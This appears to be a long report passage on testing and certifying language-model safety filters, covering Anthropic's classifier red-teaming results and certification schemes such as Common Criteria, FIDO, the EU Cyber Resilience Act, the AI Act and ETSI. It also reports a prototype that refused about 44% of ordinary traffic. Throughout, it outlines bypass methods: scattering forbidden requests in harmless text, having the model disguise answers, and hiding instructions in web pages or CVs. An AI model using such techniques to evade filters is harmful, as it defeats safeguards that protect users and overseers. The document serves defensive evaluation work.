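Anthropic has published much better results for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters for its Claude models. These filters target harmful requests, chiefly questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than injected instructions. The attacker is the user, who wants an answer the model should not give.

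Anthropic trains the filters on artificial examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which one filter checks the user's input and another scores the answer as the protected model produces it, so the software can stop an answer partway through.

To test a prototype filter, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

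The filter was less secure on individual questions. Sharma and colleagues report that even the hardest question received a sufficiently detailed answer in four reports, and the easiest in more than 30. If they had counted one harmful answer as a bypass, as Nasr and colleagues counted one harmful action, the attackers would have beaten the filter on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores imply, because some participants exploited the grading by producing long, loosely relevant text. Requiring more than one harmful answer makes sense for weapons, where an attacker needs reliable help with many steps. The same criterion would be too lenient for testing an agent that can send a user's private emails to a stranger, because one success may be enough.

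The team traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a software error, which let the system send up to 128 more tokens to the user after the output filter had flagged harmful content. The filter had classified the content correctly, but the product would have failed an evaluation that included the surrounding software.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which no company could accept. Anthropic then built a cheaper version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 3,000 hours of human testing do not apply to that version, so their results can't be combined with its refusal figure. The team tested it automatically, on a large set of jailbreaks kept out of the training data. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% in that test.

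In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight levels. The Decoder (2025) reported that someone passed all eight within six days, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. No one had yet found a single strategy that worked on every level.

### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first looked for weaknesses in the earlier filters. Attackers could get a request past the input filter by scattering it through harmless text, and get the answer past the output filter by having the model disguise it. Neither filter read the request and the answer together.

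These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. When the researchers applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the large difference between the two suggests that better attacks would preserve more of the model's ability.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the request. To save compute, they then added a lightweight initial check that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, a very small classifier that works from the numbers the protected model computes as it generates its answer. Because the probe uses the model's processing of the text, an attacker can't fool it by making the filter and the model read different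 content, but the full classifier still reads the text separately.

The researchers paid people to try to get four systems to answer eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Compute cost, relative to the earlier system | Traffic refused |
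|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system produced one high-risk failure and no universal jailbreak. The system used a small fraction of the compute the earlier one needed. Anthropic measured the refusal rate on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows the burden on customers far better than a small set of test prompts would.

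The table doesn't establish that the final system is the hardest to bypass. The counts are too small to rule out chance, and the protected model and some of the questions changed between rounds. The number of attempts is also a poor measure of their quality. No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

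Anthropic also used classifiers to protect Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. SecurityWeek reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. When these classifiers detect a sensitive subject, the system switches to a less capable model instead of refusing. Early data showed a switch in at most 5% of sessions.

A researcher later claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only public information. The dispute was partly about what counts as harmful, and Anthropic was judging its own product. A certification scheme would need to define harmful output in advance and have someone other than the developer judge the results.

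There is good reason to expect worse results on injected instructions. Anthropic's filters look for a narrow range of topics, and they can check a long technical answer for signs of harm. An injected instruction might ask an agent to send an email, as many users do. The filter has to determine whether the user wanted the email sent, and the topic may not help. Sharma and colleagues say their test leaves open how well the classifiers would work outside a chatbot with preset questions.

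### What the tests leave unmeasured

Each successful attack proves that a particular filter can fail at a particular threshold. The percentages don't estimate how many attacks would get through in ordinary use, where some attackers would try a standard template once and others would persist for weeks. PIGuard's 71%, for example, depends on the 80 combinations the researchers chose, the 800 attempts they allowed and the model that PIGuard was protecting.

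Only some newer benchmarks include adaptive attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) covers several detectors, including Prompt Guard 2 and a version of Llama Guard 3, but its attacker uses six fixed types of attack and gets no feedback. It explicitly excludes adaptive attackers from its scope. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of web pages with injected instructions, has an adaptive version in which a program revises each failed injection after reviewing the agent's response.

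*BrowseSafe++* also shows that a false-positive rate can depend on how software presents a page to the filter. One detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in one view, and 7.40% and 5.77% in two others. A browser maker who relied on the lowest figure could find the filter blocking more than five times as many harmless pages as expected, only because the browser extracts text differently.

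It is also unclear how much of a filter's failure is due to added text. Nasr and colleagues recorded what the agent did, but their attacker could change the instruction as well as the text around it. Pandey and Bhujang left the malicious log entry in place and recorded the verdict, but their test had no protected model to act on the entry. A full test of the browser assistant would let an adaptive attacker change only the text around a blocked line, and would measure verdicts, the assistant's behaviour and false positives, all at the same threshold. Cunningham and colleagues come closest, with human attackers and real traffic for the same system, but their results are for harmful requests rather than injected instructions.

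## How firewalls, malware scanners and biometric systems are certified

Governments that buy firewalls often require a certificate under Common Criteria, formally ISO/IEC 15408. ISO (2026) published the current edition of the standard's first part in May 2026. The standard contains a catalogue of possible requirements and a method for checking whether a product meets the ones its developer claims. It does not list features that every firewall must have.

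### A Common Criteria evaluation

A company that wants a certificate for a network firewall first writes a security target, a document that describes the product and what the company claims about it. It lists the threats the firewall should counter, the policies it should enforce and the assumptions about its surroundings, such as that its administrators are trustworthy.

It then lists two kinds of requirement. Functional requirements cover what the product must do, such as rejecting traffic that matches a rule or recording every administrator's login. Assurance requirements cover the evidence for those functions, such as the design documents the developer must supply and the tests the evaluators must run.

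The security target also defines the target of evaluation, which can be very narrow. IPA's *認証製品リスト* (2026), a Japanese government list of certified firewalls and similar products, includes two certificates for the manufacturer Juniper. One from April 2026 covers version 24.4R1 of its software on five firewall models, and one from July covers version 24.4R2-S3 on a sixth. SonicWall, another firewall manufacturer, advises buyers to look for the exact model and version on the certificate rather than assume it covers a whole product line.

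Buyers would struggle to compare two certified firewalls if every developer chose its own requirements, so user groups and governments write protection profiles, which are standard sets of requirements for one type of product. International technical communities write some of these profiles. The community for network devices, ND iTC (2025), has members from industry, government agencies, test laboratories and universities, and also publishes a document explaining how to test products against its profile. The US scheme accepts only products that claim to conform to a protection profile.

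A laboratory then compares the product with its security target. In the United States, the laboratory analyses and tests the product and writes a report, and the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the scheme, oversees and reviews the work and issues the certificate (Rolf, 2025, *US NIAP Overview*).

### What an assurance level measures

Some certificates also include an Evaluation Assurance Level, from 1 to 7. At higher levels, evaluators examine the product's design, code and development process more thoroughly. NIAP defines assurance as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its functional requirements. The level therefore reflects the strength of the evidence for the developer's claims, even if those claims are modest. A firewall with a short list of functions and a level 4 certificate may stop fewer attacks than one with a long list and a level 2 certificate.

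Microsoft obtained level 4 certificates, with some additional requirements, for several versions of Windows while still patching security flaws in them. The evaluations assumed that every system communicating with the Windows computer was under the same management and security policy. A computer on the public internet doesn't meet that assumption, so the certificate is weak evidence that it can resist attacks from there.

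Evaluators can also miss a flaw in a function they have examined. In 2017, researchers found a weakness, known as ROCA, in how some certified smart-card products generated encryption keys. According to the security target, the product used the standard method, but it used the developer's own unpublished method, which the laboratory had approved.

### Writing a language-model filter into the scheme

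The browser's maker could write many of its filter's requirements in the same way as a firewall developer would:

| Requirement | How a laboratory could check it |
|---|---|
| The software logs every verdict, with the filter's version and threshold | Send pages through and compare the log with what the laboratory sent |
| Only authorised administrators can change the threshold, the model or the policy text | Attempt each change from other accounts |
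| If the filter crashes, times out or returns an unreadable verdict, the page goes no further | Stop the filter, overload it and corrupt its answers |
| No outside text reaches the protected model without passing through the filter | Trace every route in the code, then compare the text that reaches the filter and the model |

These are properties of ordinary software, and failures in them can matter as much as wrong verdicts. A laboratory checking the last two requirements might find an error like the one that let Anthropic's system keep sending text after the output filter had flagged it. It might also find that part of a very long page never reaches the filter.

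The main requirement is harder to write. A firewall's security target might state that the product "shall deny" traffic from a list of addresses. The laboratory sends such traffic, and any that gets through reveals a fault the developer can fix. The equivalent for the browser would be that the filter shall deny every page containing an injected instruction. Even a very accurate filter would fail this requirement at its first miss. The laboratory would also need a rule for deciding which pages contain an injected instruction, because "buy from this shop" can be an ordinary advertisement.

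The developer could instead claim that the filter blocks every page scoring 0.5 or more. A laboratory could verify this completely, but a filter that scored every attack zero would also pass. An antivirus developer could claim that its product quarantines every file it classifies as malicious. The appended strings that got malware past CylancePROTECT would not contradict this claim, because the product classified the altered files as harmless.

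A more useful requirement would set a maximum bypass rate on a specified set of attacks and a maximum false-positive rate on a specified set of harmless pages. The laboratory could test both, but a good result would be weak evidence that the filter resists adaptive attacks, as PIGuard's results showed.

The developer might try to avoid this problem by assuming that no page contains text aimed at the filter. Like the one about Windows, this assumption could make the certificate accurate but nearly useless to anyone browsing the web.

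Common Criteria evaluators also search for vulnerabilities themselves, and how thoroughly they search depends on the attack potential they have to consider. In a language-model filter, they would probably find additions to the input that change its verdict. A firewall developer would fix the fault and resubmit the product, but although a filter developer could retrain the model, another search might well find new additions. The scheme would therefore need to allow some failure rate and specify how to measure it.

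### Certified AI products so far

As of October 2026, Common Criteria appears to have no protection profile, technical community or certified product specifically for language-model filters. A certified product might still contain such a filter, because the public lists give product names and versions but do not list every component.

Some certified products are related to AI but are not content filters. According to sec-certs, a website that compares certificates, the Dutch scheme certified Huawei's MindSpore 1.9, a framework for building and running AI models, in April 2024. In 2022, Singapore certified the X-PHY AI Cyber Secure SSD, a storage drive that sec-certs lists under data protection.

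A filter sold as an application might qualify for certification under a more general profile, NIAP's *Protection Profile for Application Software*, which covers office suites, PDF readers, phone apps and programs running in the cloud. But because its requirements must also suit PDF readers, the profile can't set a maximum bypass rate. A buyer who saw the certificate advertised on the filter's packaging would have to read the security target to learn that nobody had evaluated the filter's verdicts.

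ISO has a project, numbered 26160, to explain how evaluators should apply the existing assurance requirements to AI. It is also considering a new class of functional requirements for AI. A working group has prepared a draft, but the project is at an early stage.

The International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) met in Rome from 28 September to 1 October 2026. Its agenda included a French proposal for evaluating products that contain AI and a talk on compliance for systems with language models. It also listed updates from technical communities working on biometrics, network devices, databases, drive encryption, and printers and copiers.

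Another talk, *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), proposed a profile for machine-learning systems in general. The presenters favour conventional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing, focused on the assets specific to AI systems, over evaluations that concentrate on exploiting the model. Their approach could help a laboratory check who can replace a filter's model or change its threshold. But an evaluation that left out attacks on the model would miss the main weakness of a language-model filter, because a string appended to the input gets past the filter by exploiting the model.

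### Filters between classified networks

Governments have long relied on filters where a mistake could do serious harm, such as in cross-domain transfer solutions. These systems move data between networks in different security domains, according to Bachicha, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories. For example, an analyst may need to bring a document from an unclassified network into a secret one. The filter has to stop malicious content from coming in or secrets from going out, and an attacker may have written the document.

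In the United States, the general control on information flow is AC-4 in NIST SP 800-53, the government's catalogue of security controls. The National Security Agency (NSA) adds requirements through its Raise the Bar programme. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the programme applies to all cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information and to those sold for export.

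CSIAC (2024), a US defence information centre, lists a July 2022 baseline document that sets design and implementation requirements. One NSA office develops filtering requirements and runs the government's testing programme, so developers have detailed requirements and a specialist tester.

*Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, by Owl Cyber Defense, which sells these systems, describes two principles that would also suit a language-model filter. The developer must implement each transfer and filtering function independently, so that one flaw doesn't defeat the whole system. The developer must also leave no way to bypass the security measures through the data stream, the hardware or the physical surroundings.

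These two principles alone don't exclude a learned classifier. A developer could add one to a series of independent filters without weakening the others, as long as it could only block content. Letting it approve something another filter had rejected, or using it as the only check, would be much riskier. The principles don't determine whether NSA's testers would give the classifier any credit.

Agencies also use filters that change content instead of only classifying it. Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity* describes "pre-filtering", which can strip malware from a document or email before it enters a network. The browser's maker could similarly delete all invisible text from a page before the assistant reads it. This would remove the hidden line in the example regardless of its filter score, but the page's author could still put an instruction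 in visible text.

Passing the tests doesn't automatically allow an agency to use the product. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) ties the authorisation of cross-domain systems to the department's wider risk management process. An official has to consider the networks and data involved, so approval for one connection doesn't mean the filter is acceptable for another.

### Biometrics: certifying a classifier that makes mistakes

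Biometric certification comes closest to what a language-model filter needs. A face or fingerprint reader calculates how closely a sample matches a stored one and compares the result with a threshold. Certifiers accept that it sometimes makes mistakes even when nobody is attacking it.

Biometric certification tests measure three main error rates. The false accept rate is the share of attempts by the wrong person that the system accepts. The false reject rate is the share of attempts by the right person that it rejects. The impostor attack presentation accept rate, or IAPAR, is how often attacks with something like a mask or a fake fingerprint succeed.

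The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for signing in without passwords, certifies biometric components and accredits the laboratories that test them. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets these limits for components used in sign-in devices:

| | BioLevel 1 | BioLevel 1+ | BioLevel 2 | BioLevel 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects for the two ordinary error rates | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
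| False accept rate | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| False reject rate | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Subjects for attack tests | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| IAPAR | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

For the two ordinary error rates, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval must be below the limit. A product can therefore fail even if its measured rate is just below the limit, because the test might have underestimated the true rate.

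The laboratory calculates the false accept rate by comparing samples from different people. 25 subjects form 300 pairs, and 245 form 29,890. A test on 300 pairs can't establish an error rate of 0.01%, even if the system never confuses two people. At BioLevels 1 and 2, the developer must also document its own evidence for the 0.01% rate. Another passage in the requirements assigns the 0.01% limit to BioLevels 2 and 2+, but the numbers of subjects fit the table, which assigns it to 1+ and 2+.

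FIDO's attack test uses 14 kinds of fake, called species, from two levels. Fakes belong to the same species if they are made the same way and differ only in the person they imitate. IAPAR is calculated separately for each species, so a face reader's success in stopping every printed photo can't offset a weakness against masks.

FIDO takes several definitions from ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing and reporting on biometric presentation attacks, and adds its own limits. *ISO PAD and FIDO Comparison* (2022), from the biometric testing laboratory iBeta, describes FIDO's test as a full-system test, in which an attack succeeds only if the whole system accepts the impostor. Testing a content filter together with the model it protects would apply the same principle.

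The FIDO Alliance warns that the false accept rate does not measure how a biometric system would respond to a dedicated attack. The "impostors" in that test present their own face or finger and do not try to look like someone else, so a system with a low false accept rate still needs the attack test. A filter's bypass rate on a fixed list of attacks has a similar limitation.

Several of FIDO's other rules would carry over well:

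- The developer chooses the threshold, but the laboratory must keep it fixed and use the same one for both ordinary error rates.
- The target of evaluation includes everything from capturing the sample to making the decision. For the browser's filter, it would include the software that extracts and splits the page.
- The developer must describe the permitted ways of building the component into another product. If it permits protective covers over a camera, for example, the laboratory must make sure they don't impair the system. A filter's developer could likewise list the permitted ways of splitting text and the protected models it supports.
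- When a laboratory tests software separately from the device, it has exclusive access to the test copy, and the developer doesn't receive the test images. A laboratory for language-model filters could keep its attacks confidential in the same way, so that the developer couldn't train on them.

FIDO has also changed its limits. It set the false reject limit at 3% in a 2017 draft and raised it to 5% in 2020. Its 2018 draft rules required most types of attack to succeed less than 20% of the time, but allowed a few to succeed in up to half of attempts. FIDO changed the limit on attack success to 7% in 2020 and introduced a lower certification level with a 15% limit a year later. In 2023 it added deepfake videos to the attack tests. A scheme for language-model filters would probably need similar revisions as attacks and filters improve.

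The FIDO Alliance's newer programme for checking a selfie against an identity document allows an impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of spoofing attempts the system accepts, of up to 7% for any one type of attack and 4% across all types. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program* reports that certification requires at least 10,000 test verifications.

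Common Criteria can accommodate error rates too. Its technical community for biometrics, the Biometrics iTC, has a module that adds biometric requirements to a protection profile. The accompanying test document includes false accept rates, false reject rates and IAPAR among its terms. A requirement for a language-model filter could use the same approach if someone could define the attacks.

### Why text is harder to test than fake fingerprints

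To fool a fingerprint reader, an attacker needs a usable copy of the victim's print, materials to make a fake, and access to the reader. Each new attempt takes some physical work. Text takes almost no effort to vary, so a program can try hundreds of versions of one attack.

The risk from a given error rate depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. FIDO gives the example of a device that allows five biometric attempts and then asks for something else, such as a PIN. If an attack has a 7% chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 30% in five attempts and 99.9% in 100. Real attempts aren't independent. Many may fail for the same reason, which would make these figures too high, but an attacker who learns from each response can do better than they suggest.

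The operator of a hosted filter can limit the number of attempts, much as a phone limits attempts to unlock it. But an attacker with a private copy of the filter can refine the injected text on that copy until it passes, and then needs only one attempt against the browser.

Text is also harder to sort into species. FIDO's test works only if fakes made by the same method behave similarly enough for a sample to represent the rest. With injected instructions, changes to the wording or the surrounding text may affect the results much more, as Biswas's test of ProtectAI-v2 showed. A laboratory that tested 14 categories of injected instruction might choose examples that the filter handles unusually well, and would have little basis for extending the result to other wording.

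The correct answer is also often less clear for a content filter than for a fingerprint scanner, which only has to decide whether a print belongs to the enrolled person. Whether an instruction in an email is an injection depends on who wrote it and what the user authorised. Two laboratories could label the same emails differently and so report different bypass rates for the same filter.

A certifier could still borrow FIDO's method of setting a limit for each type of attack. For text, a limit of 7% would mean very little unless the requirement also specified how many attempts the attacker gets, what the attacker learns after each one, and whether success means one bypass or a certain share of all attempts.

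### Would an "AI firewall" be a firewall under EU law?

FIDO certification is voluntary, and Common Criteria certification mostly matters to companies selling to governments. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) could make outside assessment compulsory for some filters. The Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU. Manufacturers of most products can assess their own compliance, but stricter procedures apply to "important" products, which the Act divides into two classes.

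Antivirus software belongs to class I, whose manufacturers can assess their own products if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards. Firewalls belong to class II, which always requires third-party assessment. If an "AI firewall" counts as a firewall, its manufacturer can't certify it alone.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* describes firewalls as products that protect a connected network or system from unauthorised access by monitoring and restricting traffic. The category explicitly includes web application firewalls and anti-spam gateways. The regulation doesn't mention filters for AI prompts, but states that its examples are not exhaustive.

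A filter placed between the internet and a company's chatbot could fit this description. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* describes a product that uses Meta's Llama model to detect and block harmful prompts at the network level. The product monitors and restricts traffic to a connected system. Judging the meaning of text doesn't rule it out, since an anti-spam gateway may do the same.

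The words "unauthorised access" are the main obstacle. Someone who asks a public chatbot a forbidden question is allowed to use the chatbot, so blocking the question may not count as preventing unauthorised access. There is a stronger case that blocking injected instructions counts, because they can let an outsider use an assistant's access to someone else's email or files.

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk* (2026), a plan for testing AI security products, distinguishes them from web application firewalls. It describes the firewalls as filtering malicious web traffic, and the AI products as governing prompts, retrieved material, outputs and agents' actions. This classification has no legal force, but a manufacturer could use a similar argument to claim that its product isn't a firewall.

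How a company sells the filter may matter more than its name, because the European Commission classifies a product by its core functionality. A browser with a built-in filter is still a browser. Browsers with AI agents are explicitly in class I, so the filter wouldn't move the product to class II. The browser's maker would still have to consider the filter when showing that the whole browser is secure.

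A separate gateway that screens traffic to AI systems is more likely to be a class II firewall. A software library or downloadable model is less likely to qualify, because it classifies text but leaves the customer's application to block it. A filter that exists only as a hosted service may fall outside the Act, which covers products and the remote processing they depend on. This could apply to Cloudflare's service, despite the word "firewall" in its name.

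Manufacturers have little time to settle these questions. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 and takes full effect on 11 December 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *FAQ on the Cyber Resilience Act from a legal perspective*. The duty to report certain security problems began on 11 September 2026, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU guides firms on cyber-resilience law* (2026). Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted non-binding guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, including on assessing important products.

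Even if a filter is in class II, the Act doesn't set a maximum bypass rate. Its essential requirements apply to everything from baby monitors to firewalls, and manufacturers must meet them in proportion to the product's risks and intended use. An assessor could ask how the manufacturer tested the filter against added text and whether the results justify its advertised use, but would need a more specific standard to decide whether a particular bypass rate was acceptable.

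## What AI standards and audits ask about filters

An assessor who needs something more specific than the Cyber Resilience Act could turn to the standards and guidance written for AI security. To find out whether a document would help with a language-model filter, the assessor could check four things:

- Does it mention filters?
- Does it treat a filter that is itself a language model as something attackers can target?
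- Does it require an adaptive test?
- Does it set a pass mark, such as a maximum bypass rate?

The main European documents require developers to address attacks on AI. Those already in force leave developers to choose which attacks to test and what result is good enough.

### The AI Act's duty of resilience

The EU's AI Act places its strictest security duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A tool that ranks job applications is probably high-risk, while a general browser assistant probably isn't. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV to rank them first, and the developer could add a filter to catch such instructions.

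The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5 requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

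The article doesn't mention filters, but a language-model filter is an AI model, and a string that changes its verdict from "block" to "allow" causes it to make a mistake. The applicant may be allowed to submit a CV without being authorised to change how the tool ranks it. The article's wording therefore fits injected instructions better than the Cyber Resilience Act's description of a firewall, which depends on "unauthorised access".

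The duty applies to the whole hiring tool. If the hidden line gets past the filter but the ranking model ignores it, the tool may still be resilient. The tool's developer is responsible for its resilience even if another company made the filter. An assessor would therefore need to know how often the filter is bypassed and what happens afterward.

Buyers may not learn the filter's bypass rate. Paragraph 3 requires the developer to state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use, but it has no equivalent requirement for cybersecurity. The developer could report how well the tool ranks ordinary applications without revealing how many hidden instructions get past the filter.

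Paragraph 2 directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance, so a common test may come later. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Nolte and colleagues identified shortcomings in the Act's provisions on these subjects, intending to inform the development of those benchmarks and methods.

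Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for hiring tools and other listed uses to 2 December 2027, and for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Private companies' systems already in service by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

The EU usually leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* names these organisations as CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

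CEN and CENELEC are writing the standard for Article 15(5) and circulated a draft, prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, in May 2026. DIN, the German standards body, accepted public comments on it until 15 July. In June, the iTeh Standards catalogue listed a planned publication date of 12 January 2027.

The draft's definitions help to sort the ways in which added text can change a filter's verdict:

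- An **adversarial example** (3.2.2) is an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. One sentence added to a CV could qualify. Ten pages of harmless text might not, because the change isn't small.
- **Model evasion** (3.2.17) is an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. This covers any addition that gets a blocked CV through, whatever its length or content.
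- **Indirect prompt injection** (3.2.20) means placing instructions in data that an AI system later processes. This covers a note telling the filter to approve the CV, but not harmless padding, because padding contains no instructions.

A laboratory that tested the filter only against the draft's definition of prompt injection could therefore miss bypasses that use ordinary text. Model evasion is the most useful category for testing whether a filter can be manipulated.

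Clause 10.3 covers measures against adversarial attacks and evasion, and clause 10.6 covers threats to generative models. Clause 11.5 covers adversarial testing, including what the tester assumes the attacker knows.

A tester with a complete copy of the filter could still run only a fixed list of attacks, which wouldn't be an adaptive test. To require one, a standard would have to make the tester revise failed attacks based on the results and specify how many attempts to allow.

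The draft might set a pass mark in clause 11.9, on acceptance criteria. Its scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. But clause 11.9 is less than a page long, so it probably lacks the separate limits for many kinds of attack that FIDO's biometric requirements contain. A specific bypass rate is also unlikely because the standard has to suit image recognition and credit scoring as well as text filters.

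The standard's introduction lets developers use alternatives when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, provided they justify the choice in the technical documentation. It also states that following the standard doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. Both provisions are sensible in a young field, but they give an assessor less reason to reject a filter that adaptive attacks defeat.

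In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If members approve a draft at the comment stage, the organisations can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, even a valid request from a standards body for a stricter, adaptive test might not affect the first edition.

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that the Commission has listed it. A developer that follows the standard is presumed to meet Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The presumption doesn't extend to Article 15, so the hiring tool's developer would still have to show that the tool resists attacks.

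### ETSI's baseline for AI security

ETSI develops European standards for telecommunications and digital technology. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, became a European Standard in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

It isn't limited to high-risk systems, so the maker of the browser assistant could use it too. It covers companies that develop AI models and companies that build them into their own systems. If the browser's maker adopts another company's filter, both companies have responsibilities.

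ETSI's standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The standard's only provision that mentions guardrails, 5.2.4-1.1, is a recommendation, so a company could ignore it and still meet every requirement. It advises developers to document guardrails, along with the system's limitations and possible failure modes.

ETSI defines guardrails as predefined constraints or rules that limit an AI system's "outputs and behaviours". An output filter fits this definition fairly well. A filter that checks a web page before the assistant reads it fits less well, although it is also meant to control what the assistant does.

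ETSI's general provisions on AI models are more useful. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and the companies operating AI systems to ensure that these systems can withstand adversarial attacks. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate an AI model with specially crafted inputs so that it makes errors. Since the filter is an AI model, text written to lower its score meets this definition.

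Taken literally, "withstand" could mean that a filter fails if it is bypassed even once, and no language-model filter is likely to meet that requirement. But other provisions suggest a looser reading. Operators can consider cost and their tolerance for risk when choosing controls (5.1.3-1.3), and the standard accepts that AI systems will remain riskier even with controls in place (5.1.3-4). The standard doesn't give assessors a numerical threshold for how many bypasses are acceptable.

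ETSI also requires developers to test every model, application and system they release as part of a security assessment (5.2.5-1). This covers a filter released as a separate model, so ETSI requires a kind of component test. The standard recommends independent testers with relevant skills (5.2.5-2.1), but it doesn't specify whether they should adapt their attacks, how long they should try or what result is acceptable.

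The standard doesn't ensure that companies test for injected instructions. Its introduction names indirect prompt injection as a risk, but no provision mentions it. The provision on threat modelling (5.1.3-1) lists data poisoning and two kinds of attack that reveal information about the training data as examples. A competent company would add prompt injection to its threat model, but an assessor couldn't cite a provision that specifically requires it.

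Three other requirements would make a filter harder to bypass or its weaknesses easier to discover:

- A company that uses a released model shall run its evaluations again (5.2.3-3). The browser's maker can't rely only on the results published by the filter's developer.
- A developer that offers a model through an online interface shall protect it against attacks through that interface, for example by limiting queries (5.2.2-2). This helps only if the filter is hosted.
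- A developer that identifies a threat it can't resolve shall tell the companies operating the system, which shall tell their users (5.1.3-2). If an adaptive test shows that a filter has bypasses the developer can't fix, the people relying on the filter should hear about it.

The last requirement may discourage thorough testing, because a developer that runs an adaptive test may have to disclose an embarrassing weakness, while one that tries only a fixed list of attacks may have nothing to report. Requiring the adaptive test as well would remove this advantage.

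ETSI has a companion document, TS 104 216, on assessing whether AI systems conform to the standard. Assessors can use it to make their checks more consistent, but the standard does not set a maximum bypass rate.

### Guidance on threats and controls

Other documents advise organisations on attacks but set no requirements for a product. ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on security threats to AI systems, appeared in October 2026. ISO27001security's independent summary, *ISO/IEC 27090*, lists at least a dozen threats that the standard covers, including evasion and prompt injection. The standard describes each threat in about a page, including the damage it could do and how to detect and reduce it.

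This could help the browser's maker decide what to include in its threat model. A laboratory couldn't learn from it how to measure a bypass rate, and the standard sets no test that an organisation could fail. A supplier that advertises a filter as "aligned with ISO/IEC 27090" would be claiming to have used its guidance, which is weak evidence of how well the filter works.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST AI 100-2. ETSI lists the 2023 edition among its references for threat modelling, but companies can conform to ETSI's standard without using it. A taxonomy can help two laboratories use the same name for an attack, but they could still put different amounts of effort into testing it.

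OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes the best-known list of risks for language-model applications. It released the latest edition of this Top 10 on 4 August 2026, with prompt injection in first place again. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners ranked it first even though recorded incidents are relatively rare.

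Each entry in the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications describes a risk, possible attacks and ways to reduce it. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* includes guardrails among these measures. OWASP's list is meant to help developers and security teams set priorities. It isn't a test specification, so a filter that "covers the OWASP Top 10" hasn't necessarily passed any test.

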